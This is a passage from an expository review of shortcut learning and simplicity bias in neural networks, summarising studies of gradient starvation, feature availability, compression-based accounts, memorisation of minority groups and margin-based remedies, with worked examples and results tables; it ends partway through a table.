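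The optimiser still matters. Gradient descent and Adam can approach different solutions even when they train the same linear model. Teney and colleagues accept that their results don't invalidate earlier work on gradient descent, and Mingard and colleagues think the optimiser probably affects which features a network learns. Most likely, common architectures make simple functions easy to find, and the optimiser then favours some of them over others. Only the optimiser's effect is strictly implicit regularisation, since the rest is an inductive bias of the architecture. To change that bias, engineers would have to replace something like the activation function, not just the training procedure.

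### Contained noise, unneeded complexity

Whatever its source, the bias doesn't stop networks from memorising wrong labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the entire training set, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. But the error stayed below the 90% expected from random guessing, so the networks were still learning from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

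*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes an analysis by Bartlett and colleagues of linear regression and simplified two-layer networks, in which the learned function is the sum of a simple component and a spiky one. The simple component makes useful predictions, while the spiky one fits the noise in individual training examples and has little effect elsewhere. Implicit regularisation can thus limit how much a memorised error affects other predictions. It can also keep a network from learning a needlessly complicated function when a simpler one fits the same data.

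Both benefits depend on the target being simple in a way that suits the network. Teney and colleagues trained networks to classify lists of whole numbers by the remainder of their sum after division by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label alternate more quickly, so the target has higher frequencies. A ReLU network could fit the training data for all three tasks but generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activations solved all three after the researchers biased them towards more complex functions.

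In later work, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an algorithm to search for the best activation function for each task. For image classification, it found functions nearly identical to ReLU and GeLU. For several other tasks, it found functions that biased the network towards greater complexity, and these performed better.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that it is misleading to justify the preference for simple functions by calling it Occam's razor. In classical learning theory, the gap between training and test error is provably small if the whole *class* of candidate rules is limited enough. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an *individual* rule, so the claim that simpler functions generalise better, among those that fit the training data, relies on an assumption about the data. That assumption seems reasonable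 for photographs, given how well ReLU networks classify them, but the remainder tasks show that it can fail.

Even where the assumption holds, it applies only to new examples from the training distribution. If a shortcut and the intended concept agree on those examples, a preference for simplicity may still favour one over the other, but it can easily favour the shortcut, as experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* show.

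### Simple by which measure?

Norm, frequency and description length can rank the same two rules differently. For example, suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 127. One rule accepts the odd numbers, and another accepts the numbers from 23 to 58 and from 81 to 102.

| Measure | Odd numbers | 23–58 and 81–102 | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | the label changes 127 times | the label changes 4 times | the two ranges |
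| Description length | "no, yes", repeated 64 times | four arbitrary boundaries | odd numbers |
| Norm, with the number as one input | the output bends at 126 points | the output bends at 8 points | the two ranges |
| Norm, with seven binary digits as inputs | one weight, on the last digit | no linear rule works | odd numbers |

The third row applies to a ReLU network with one hidden layer whose output follows a straight line between each pair of neighbouring numbers. Each bend requires at least one unit with non-zero weights, so more bends mean a larger total weight. The last row shows the same two rules with the numbers written in binary, which reverses the ranking.

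Even a change of units can alter how much the minimum-norm solution relies on a feature. In the earlier example with features (1, 2) and target 5, the first feature contributes 1 to the prediction and the second contributes 4. If someone records the first feature in units a tenth of the size, its value becomes 10. The minimum-norm solution is then about (0.48, 0.10), and the first feature's share of the prediction rises from 20% to 96%.

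Description length has the same problem, because it depends on the language of the description. Sterkenburg and colleagues warn of a similar problem with counting parameters. The curves sin(α*x*) have only one parameter, α, but with suitable values of α they can produce every possible labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points.

The measures often agree. Teney and colleagues found that frequency, polynomial order and compressibility were closely correlated across their random networks. Periodic rules like the remainder tasks are an exception, because they are short to write down but have high frequencies. The ReLU network failed to generalise on two of those tasks, so a short description in words or arithmetic is a poor guide to what is simple for such a network.

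That makes it hard to predict whether simplicity bias will favour "dog" or "four-legged animal". The network receives pixels, so which rule is simpler for it depends on its architecture and on how the training images vary, even if the broader category is easier for a person to describe.

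## Why does gradient descent pick up shortcuts first?

It is hard to tell which of two categories of photograph is simpler for a network, so researchers build datasets in which they control how well each feature predicts the label and how complicated a rule must be to use it. Networks trained on these datasets often learn one feature and make almost no use of others that are at least as informative.

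### Ignoring a better feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. Their simplest feature is linear, with positive examples between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In a "slab" feature, positive and negative examples occupy alternating ranges of values, so five slabs need four thresholds and seven need six.

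In one of their datasets, every example has 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs, and each feature determines the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers scrambled some of them by substituting random values unrelated to the label. They used the AUC to measure how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones. Scrambling the linear feature lowered the AUC to 0.50. Scrambling all 49 slab features left it at 1.00, as did scrambling 249 of them in a larger version of the dataset. Scrambling the slab features also barely changed the network's outputs, so it was just as confident when many of those features pointed to the other label.

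Networks could learn the slab features. When the linear feature was removed, networks trained on the same number of examples used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

The same thing happened with images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, and the digit 0 always came with a car and the digit 1 with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks relied entirely on the digits. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

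A preference among equally good features may seem harmless until the data shift. But Shah and colleagues also made the linear feature noisy, so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, while every seven-slab feature still predicted all of them. They chose the training settings by a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. A network with one hidden layer of 200 units then had these accuracies:

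| Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training examples | 99.8% |
| New examples | 94.9% |
| New examples, slab features scrambled | 94.6% |
| New examples, linear feature scrambled | 49.8% |

The network had apparently memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature got wrong. It misclassified about 5% of new examples from the training distribution, and it could have avoided all of these errors by using a slab feature. So simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even without a shift in the data.

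These results also limit how far we can apply the maximum-margin theorem for linear models to networks. A boundary that combined all 50 features would lie much farther from the examples than one that used only the linear feature. Shah and colleagues studied a smaller dataset with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many irrelevant ones. They proved that a network with one hidden layer learns to rely almost entirely on the linear feature, even if the slab feature offers a much larger margin. Their proof covers only the training of the hidden layer, with a particular loss and small initial weights.

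### Colour before shape

Researchers can count straight pieces for features they design for that purpose, but not for properties like colour or shape. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared such properties by training networks on images of simple objects. Colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together in these images, so any one of them predicted which of three labels an image had. They then tested the networks on images in which the properties no longer varied together. If small objects had label 1 in training, triangles label 2 and blue objects label 3, the label a network gives to a small blue triangle shows which property it relies on.

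A plain network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, each trained from ten random starting points, all relied mainly on colour. The plain network and the transformer labelled nearly every test image by its colour, and their accuracy for the other properties was 33.3%, the same as guessing. ResNet20 also used size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the main cue.

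On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single property dominated. The three together didn't fully account for the networks' accuracy, which suggests the networks also used something the researchers hadn't labelled.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet20 that could learn each property with a training error below 1%:

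| Property | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This order matches ResNet20's preferences. The match isn't strong evidence by itself, because parameter counts are only a rough measure of complexity and four properties can be ordered in only 24 ways.

In a further supporting experiment, the researchers took networks that each relied on a known property, changed their parameters by a random amount, and retrained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that had relied on colour did so again even after large changes, while those that had relied on another property switched to colour more often as the changes got larger. Colour-based solutions therefore seem to occupy a larger region of parameter space, which is consistent with Mingard and colleagues' finding that simple functions correspond to more parameter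 settings.

### Predictive and available

A feature can be easy to use without being very informative. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. They built datasets in which they could vary the two separately.

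Each example in these experiments starts from two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the spurious feature. The sign of the core number matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the spurious number matches it 90% of the time or less. Each number scales its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and the network's input is the sum of the two resulting vectors. Amplifying one of the numbers before this step makes that feature more available without making it more predictive.

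The statistically optimal classifier may use both features, so some reliance on the spurious one isn't a fault. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured shortcut bias, which is how much more a network relied on the spurious feature than the optimal classifier did. When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred a spurious feature even when it was less predictive than the core feature. With 64-fold amplification and a predictivity of 85%, shortcut bias grew as the researchers added layers.

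Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer with ReLU or tanh activations was enough to create a bias. Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, using several approximations. A change of units did alter how the linear model in the earlier example divided its prediction between two features, but that model had only one training example, which left its weights largely undetermined. The 3,200 noisy examples used here leave much less freedom in choosing the best linear rule.

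The researchers also made images in which a circle's colour was the spurious feature and a square's colour was the core feature. ResNet-18, another convolutional network, relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was four times as large as the square, even if its colour was less predictive. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

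Straight pieces, parameter counts and availability are three different ways to make "easy to learn" precise, and researchers haven't settled on one. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), they also still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and any such definition has to compare features. The experiments with coloured shapes illustrate the need for comparison, because networks mostly ignored size when they could use colour but relied on it when they couldn't.

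### Gradient starvation

A preference for easy features explains which feature a network learns first, but not why it fails to learn the others in the many thousands of training steps that remain. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) traces this failure to the usual classification loss.

For a linear model with labels *y* = ±1, the logistic loss on one example pushes the weight of feature *j* by

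$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \frac{y\,x_j}{1 + e^{m}}, \qquad m = y\,(w \cdot x)$$

Here *m* is the example's margin, not divided by the size of the weights. The denominator is the same for every feature, so once one feature gives the example a large margin, the gradient shrinks for all of them.

Suppose all the weights start at zero, so *m* = 0 and the factor 1/(1 + *e*^*m*) is 0.5. If the background alone raises the margin to 5, the factor drops to about 0.0067. The example's gradient on the weight for the bird's shape is then about 75 times smaller than at the start, even though the shape is as informative as before.

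In the description of spectral bias, the components of the error shrink more or less independently. This fits the squared error, but with the logistic loss, progress on one feature slows progress on the others.

Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation by comparing solutions at the end of training. Let *s*ᵢ be the strength of feature *i* in the training data and *z*ⱼ* the trained network's response to feature *j*. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

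$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

which means that making feature *i* stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to feature *j*. They prove that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the two are slightly coupled, for a network that is so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters.

The effect can appear abruptly. In one small experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then separated them using only the horizontal coordinate, with a boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisers did not change this.

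If large margins cause starvation, limiting them should help the network learn other features. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's outputs. They used Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits in which the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. In training, colour matched the label 90% of the time in one part of the data and 80% in the other, but in the test data it matched only 10% of the time. Conventional training reached 23.7% test accuracy, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.0%.

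With the digits removed and only the colours left, both networks scored 9.4%, so spectral decoupling hadn't stopped the network from learning the colour rule. That network had also learned the digits' shapes and was less confident in colour, so shape could determine the prediction when the two disagreed.

Colored MNIST is an imperfect test of starvation, however. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even perfect use of shape gives only 75% accuracy. Colour was more predictive in training, so a network that preferred it was making good use of the training data. The researchers also tuned all the methods on the test environment, which they acknowledge isn't generally possible.

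Spectral decoupling brought a similar improvement on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. The method raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. It required a modified version of the penalty with four settings to tune.

Starvation can be useful too. If the strongest features in the training data also work on new data, it can keep a network from fitting weaker ones that don't. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn to follow the arrows, and once it does, learning chess would do little to lower the training loss. They think the problem is that the network learns nothing else, not that it learns the arrows.

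### A shortcut beside an XOR

The mathematical results on starvation assume that the network is approximately linear in its parameters. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a related result without that assumption, but for a very simple task.

Each input is a list of *d* values, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two, so it is +1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ and −1 if they are equal. The third value, *x*₃, equals the label with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the share of minority examples. The other *d* − 3 values are random. The core feature is the combination of *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the spurious feature is *x*₃.

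Neither *x*₁ nor *x*₂ is correlated with the label on its own, so a network has to combine them before they become useful. A network that puts a little weight on *x*₃ makes better predictions straight away.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and its output adds up their values after multiplying each by an output weight *a*. Gradient descent trains both layers on the logistic loss, with a fresh random batch at every step. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide this process into three phases:

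- **Phase Ia** is very short. In each hidden unit, the weight on *x*₃ comes to have the same sign as the output weight *a*.
- **Phase Ib** is also short. Because the signs match, the weight on *x*₃ grows exponentially. The weights on the core feature grow too, but each step gives them an extra push that is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction matches *x*₃ on almost all inputs.
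- **Phase II** takes up most of training. Majority examples now have large margins, so the gradient shrinks. The weight on *x*₃ grows more slowly, and the core feature hardly grows at all.

Phase II resembles starvation, but here the network is free to learn new features in its hidden layer. The theorem states that, after a number of steps roughly proportional to log *d* divided by the learning rate,

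$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{majority}} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{minority}} \le d^{-C}$$

with probability at least 1 − *d*^(−*C*), for a large enough constant *C*. As *d* grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy tends to 0, which is worse than guessing. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that this happens with an amount of data that would be enough to learn the XOR if *x*₃ weren't correlated with the label.

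The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so the minority share has to vanish as *d* grows. The reason is in how the weight on *x*₃ changes during Phase II:

$$\Delta w_3 \approx \eta\, w_3 \left(1 - \lambda - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma}}\right)$$

where η is the learning rate and γ is the typical size of the margin. The weight stops growing when γ reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), because the pull from the minority examples then balances the pull from the majority. With a minority share of 1%, that happens at a margin of about 4.6, and with 10%, at about 2.2. Since the margin stays limited, the gradient that could teach the network the XOR doesn't disappear.

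Preliminary evidence suggests that networks eventually learn the XOR when λ stays constant. In simulations with *d* = 100 and a large enough minority share, the weights on *x*₃ grew and then shrank, and several hidden units picked up the XOR at around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly but kept the spurious feature, with some hidden units specialising in the XOR and others in *x*₃.

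The researchers also analysed a simplified model with a single hidden unit, in which the core feature always overtakes the spurious one if λ is constant. How long this takes depends strongly on λ. For example, if the weight on the core feature starts at 0.01, their formula gives a wait about 4.7 times as long for a minority share of 1% as for 10%. They did not give a full proof for networks with many units.

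Real datasets usually have a fixed minority share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Training on them also reuses a limited set of examples, whereas this network receives new ones at every step.

### When a longer rule pays off

If a core feature is more predictive but harder to learn, more data should eventually favour it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, estimate how much data that takes by treating learning as compression. Imagine sending the labels of *N* training examples to someone who already has the inputs. The message first describes a rule *p* and then gives whatever information is needed to recover the labels from the rule's predictions. Its total length in bits is

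$$\text{total}(p) = L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the rule's description. A more complicated rule costs more to describe, but that cost is paid once. Every example, by contrast, adds to the cost of an inaccurate rule.

As an illustration, suppose a shortcut gives the right label for 90% of the training examples and a rule based on the core feature gives it for 99%. With well-calibrated probabilities, the shortcut costs 0.469 bits per example and the core rule costs 0.081. If the core rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter message once there are about 10,000 / 0.388 ≈ 25,800 examples. The better the shortcut works in training, the later this crossover comes:

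| Shortcut's accuracy in training | Cost per example (bits) | Examples before the core rule pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 | 25,800 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 48,600 |
| 98% | 0.141 | 165,000 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

If a shortcut predicts every training label correctly, a learner that favours rules with short descriptions will prefer it to the core rule, which takes longer to describe and can't predict those labels any better. Training on more of the same data doesn't change this, because the shortcut makes no errors on that data either.

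To test whether real networks behave like this, Marty and colleagues had to measure *L*(*p*). They trained networks on data in which only one feature predicted the label, and added up the extra loss the networks incurred before they had fully learned that feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The account therefore uses how quickly networks learn each feature separately to predict which one they will use when both are available, but it doesn't explain why they learn colour more easily than shape.

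The experiments used a version of Colored MNIST in which the digit's shape was the core feature and its colour a simple spurious feature. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and switched to shape when trained on more. They switched at smaller dataset sizes when colour was less predictive, as the theory implies. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976.

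In other experiments, the images also contained a watermark, drawn from a set of arbitrary pixel patterns that the network had to memorise. The watermark was highly predictive in the training data. Here, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then declined as networks learned the watermarks. More data can therefore stop a network from relying on a simple spurious feature and later lead it to rely on a complicated one. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can sometimes act as regularisation.

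The theory predicts an abrupt switch because it compares rules that each use a single kind of feature. Real networks changed more gradually and combined features near the crossover. The results also come from one partly artificial dataset. Still, the theory may explain why the networks relied on a 95% linear feature and ignored perfect slab features. Shah and colleagues had enough data for a network to learn the slabs in isolation, but a network may need more data before the slabs displace a simpler feature.

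### When a less accurate model wins

A similar trade-off also follows from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning developed by Sumio Watanabe. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use the theory to argue that training can favour a simpler solution even when a more complicated one fits the data better.

The theory applies to Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters given the data, instead of searching for a single best one. The probability of a solution includes all the settings close to it, so a solution in a broad region of low loss has an advantage over one in a narrow region. The local learning coefficient measures this breadth, and it is lower for simpler solutions with broader regions.

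Suppose a simple solution has a learning coefficient that is lower by *c* than that of an accurate solution, but its average loss per example is higher by *b*. After *n* examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is approximately

$$c \log n - b\,n$$

The simple solution is more probable as long as *n*/log *n* is less than *c*/*b*. If *c* = 50 and *b* = 0.01, this holds up to about 54,500 examples. Beyond that, the accurate solution is more probable, because *n* grows faster than log *n*.

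In the compression account, the shorter rule's advantage is a fixed number of bits, whereas here the simpler solution's advantage grows with log *n*. This matters most when the shortcut is perfect in training (*b* = 0). The odds in favour of the shortcut then grow roughly as *n*^*c*. If *c* = 1, ten times as much of the same data multiplies those odds by about ten.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to training AI systems to follow a detailed specification of human values. They argue that when data are limited, training could produce a simpler approximation even if the intended behaviour fits the data best. They present the argument as a proof of concept. It depends on how closely gradient descent resembles Bayesian inference, since the two don't necessarily arrive at the same parameters.

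As evidence of a resemblance, they cite Carroll and colleagues (2025), who trained small transformers to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input. During training, the networks first approached a solution with a lower estimated learning coefficient and then moved to one with a higher coefficient, much as the theory would predict if more training steps had the same effect as more data. In that case, the simpler solution generalised, and the networks later moved to one that memorised the training problems.

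## Why do shortcuts survive counterexamples in the training data?

The Waterbirds training set contains 240 images in which the background does not match the type of bird, so a network that used only the background could never reach zero training error. The network can fit a photograph of a waterbird on land by learning what waterbirds look like, or it can keep using the background and memorise that photograph by some detail that no other image shares. Either way the training error falls to zero, but memorising one photograph does not help the network classify new waterbirds on land.

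Shortcuts can survive even though training responds strongly to counterexamples. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) analysed a model of very wide networks in which a minority of examples contradict the shortcut. They proved that, early in training, these minority examples have a higher expected loss than they would under a network that favours neither class, and majority examples have a lower one. This holds if the shortcut's strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the strength of the core feature, where α is the majority's share of the data. With α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the shortcut has to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature. Examples with a high loss have large gradients, so a minority example then changes the parameters more than a majority example does. Whether the shortcut survives depends on whether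 those changes teach the network the core feature or only make it memorise the example.

### The cheapest way to fit the exceptions

A made-up linear problem illustrates what decides whether a shortcut survives counterexamples. The labels are +1 and −1, and the core feature always equals the label. The shortcut has size *B* = 5, and its sign matches the label in the majority examples but is wrong in the *n* minority examples. Only minority examples have a private coordinate, which has size 10 for that example and is zero for all others.

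Suppose training finds the solution with the smallest norm that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. By the maximum-margin theorem, gradient descent approaches the direction of this solution. Let *u* be the shortcut's contribution to the score of a majority example. The core feature then has to contribute the remaining 1 − *u*. In a minority example the shortcut counts against the label, so the two features together give only 1 − 2*u*, and the private coordinate has to supply the missing 2*u*. Dividing each contribution by the size of its feature gives the weights, and their squares add up to

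$$(1-u)^2 + \frac{u^2}{B^2} + n\left(\frac{2u}{10}\right)^2$$

This sum is smallest when

$$u = \frac{1}{1 + 1/B^2 + 4n/100}$$

A new minority example may have a private coordinate too, but the model has never seen it and gives it no weight. The example therefore scores 1 − 2*u*:

| Minority examples in training | Shortcut's contribution | Core feature's contribution | Score of a new minority example |
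|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | −0.67 (wrong) |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 (undecided) |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | +0.11 (right) |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.60 (right) |

In every row, the model fits the whole training set and gives each example a score of exactly 1. With four minority examples, the core feature, the shortcut and the four private coordinates each get a weight of 1/6, so the squared norm is 1/6. A model that used only the core feature would have a squared norm of 1.

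The number of majority examples doesn't appear in the formula, so four exceptions lead to the same solution among a hundred examples as among a million. How easily the model can memorise matters much more. If the private coordinates have size *s*, the switch comes at *n* = (*s*²/4)(1 − 1/*B*²). Doubling *s* to 20 raises this from 24 to 96, because a larger coordinate needs a smaller weight. With *s* still at 10, making the shortcut ten times as large raises it only to about 25. Without private coordinates, the model couldn't memorise anything, and the solution would use the core feature alone, however rare the exceptions were.

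### Larger models and a reweighted loss

If memorising lets the shortcut survive, a model with less capacity to memorise should do better on the minority. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by varying model size. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed pretrained network, converted its output into between 1 and 10,000 random features, and trained an unregularised logistic regression on those features. For CelebA, the photographs of blond and dark-haired celebrities, they trained convolutional networks of different widths.

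The training objective was not ERM. The researchers divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, so the 56 waterbirds on land counted as much in total as the 3,498 landbirds on land. The worst-group test errors were:

| Dataset | Best underparameterised model | Models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| CelebA | 25.6% | above 60% |

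The best Waterbirds model had only 90 random features and still misclassified 17.7% of its worst group in training. Larger models had a lower average test error, but they fitted the minority examples without learning anything that worked on new ones.

With ERM, the worst-group error was high at every size, at about 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA. So the finding that larger models do worse on the minority applies to reweighted training. A small model trained by ERM can get a few exceptions wrong with little effect on its average loss. Reweighting makes those errors add more to the loss, and a model that can't memorise the exceptions has to use the core feature to get them right. A larger model can memorise them instead. Once a linear model can fit every example, the weights no longer affect the direction that gradient descent eventually approaches, because that direction solves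 a minimum-norm problem that requires every example to be on the correct side, whatever its weight.

In the theoretical part of the paper, Sagawa and colleagues assume that the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. A model that relies on the core feature then has to memorise a fixed fraction of *all* the training examples, while one that relies on the shortcut only has to memorise the minority. If the majority is large enough, the shortcut requires less memorisation. They proved that, under further conditions on the noise, a linear model with many noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds when the minority share is at most 1 in 2,001. Without the noise features, the error can stay below a quarter. They point out that the core feature needn't be the noisier one in real data.

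If this explanation is right, removing majority examples should help, because a network that uses the core feature would have fewer examples to memorise. The researchers discarded images at random until all groups were the same size, which left 4.6% of Waterbirds and 3.4% of CelebA. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on the full data. Their average errors were almost the same. In the made-up problem, removing majority examples would change nothing, because the core feature has no noise and no majority example needs memorising.

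Choosing a balanced subset this way requires group labels. Fazla and Hashemi select examples without them. They train one network to rely on the shortcut and another to learn what the first misses, then use the losses of both to choose the examples. Ordinary training on the selected 10% of Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over ordinary training on the full set.

### Two kinds of skew

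In most perception tasks the core feature isn't noisy in this sense. For example, the bird in a photograph determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, therefore studied tasks that ought to be easy. The core features determine the label through a linear rule. The shortcut takes two values, is sometimes wrong, and is independent of the core features given the label. The researchers found two reasons why a linear classifier can still rely on the shortcut.

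The first reason, geometric skew, concerns how hard it is to separate the examples. On MNIST digits, the norm of the maximum-margin classifier grew as the researchers added training examples. They don't explain the growth, but suspect that larger sets contain more of the rare and difficult cases. Fitting only the few minority examples with core features therefore takes a small norm, ‖*w*ₘᵢₙ‖, while fitting the whole training set takes a larger one, ‖*w*ₐₗₗ‖. The classifier can save on norm by using the shortcut for the majority and a rule that only has to work for the known exceptions. For a shortcut of size 1, its weight *w*ₛₚ satisfies

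$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}$$

Reversing the shortcut lowers an example's score by 2*w*ₛₚ, so an example with a score of 1 is misclassified if *w*ₛₚ is above 0.5. The lower bound guarantees a weight this large when *r* is below 1/16. As *r* approaches 1, the upper bound forces *w*ₛₚ towards zero.

Statistical skew can occur even without any geometric skew. Take the made-up problem without private coordinates, so that each example has only a core feature and a shortcut. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut here, but gradient descent approaches that classifier very slowly. If a fraction *p* of the examples belongs to the majority, the first step pushes the shortcut's weight up in proportion to 2*p* − 1. With an exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss, the pulls from the two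 groups balance when the shortcut contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

to the score. For *p* = 0.95 that is about 1.5. The shortcut's contribution stays near this value while the core feature's contribution grows with the logarithm of the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove, for all their easy tasks without geometric skew, that the ratio between the two shrinks more slowly when the shortcut is more predictive.

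In this two-feature problem, the leftover weight on the shortcut causes no errors once the core feature contributes more than the shortcut. It causes errors if the shortcut is stronger in new data than in training or, in a richer task, if an example's core features are weak.

To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of images, one in which a shortcut matched the labels and one in which it contradicted them. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Repeating an image doesn't change the geometry, so any difference had to come from the proportions. Networks trained on the unequal set relied more on the shortcut, both on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line added.

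The theorems apply to linear classifiers on the easy tasks. They also show that such a classifier doesn't rely on the shortcut if both skews are absent. For neural networks, the geometric argument is informal. The researchers use it to explain why a network's accuracy on the photographs with coloured lines dropped by at least about 10% when the link between colour and class changed.

### More examples than parameters

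Sagawa and colleagues studied models large enough to memorise their training data, and the analysis of geometric skew considers classifiers with more parameters than examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues show in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a model can favour a shortcut over a core feature that predicts the label perfectly, even when there are more examples than parameters.

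In their linear task, each input consists of a shortcut of size *B*, a core feature equal to the label, and many coordinates of random noise. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. With *B* = 10, 300 coordinates and 1,000 training examples, a model trained in the ordinary way fitted every training example but got less than 40% of the test examples right. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and 30% of those where it disagreed.

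The noise plays the same role here as the private coordinates. With about 300 noise coordinates, the inner product of an example's noise with itself is about 300, while its inner product with another example's noise is typically about 17 in size, with a random sign. A model can add a little of each minority example's noise to its weights, which raises that example's score a lot and changes the other examples' scores very little. These small changes add up as the minority grows, so memorising works best when the minority is small compared with the number of coordinates.

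The theorem makes this precise for large training sets. It applies when the minority is less than a tenth of the examples, there are enough coordinates relative to the size of the minority, and *B* is large enough. With high probability, the maximum-margin classifier then relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature, and it does no better than guessing on new minority examples. There can still be fewer coordinates than training examples.

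Puli and colleagues conclude that maximising the margin is the wrong inductive bias when a core feature determines the label. Maximum-margin training only requires the smallest margin to be large, so the majority can have much larger margins than the minority. A rule that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that, when there are more training examples than coordinates, no other rule does this (with probability 1). If a rule also used the shortcut, its noise weights would have to cancel the shortcut's effect exactly on random examples that outnumber those weights.

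Puli and colleagues' remedy is a loss that falls until the margin reaches a threshold and then rises, which favours uniform margins. One version copies the logistic loss up to a margin of *u* and mirrors it beyond that point, so margins of *u* − 1 and *u* + 1 have the same loss. Another is spectral decoupling, the penalty on squared outputs proposed in *Gradient Starvation*. Puli and colleagues argue that uniform margins explain spectral decoupling's success better than starvation does, because it also works in their linear task, which violates an assumption of the starvation theory.

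They compared four such losses with ERM on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups. None of the methods used group labels in training, but in one comparison the researchers used them to choose the training settings. Worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | ERM, settings chosen with group labels | Uniform-margin losses, same | ERM, no group labels | Uniform-margin losses, same |
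|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 69.1 | 74.5–78.7 |
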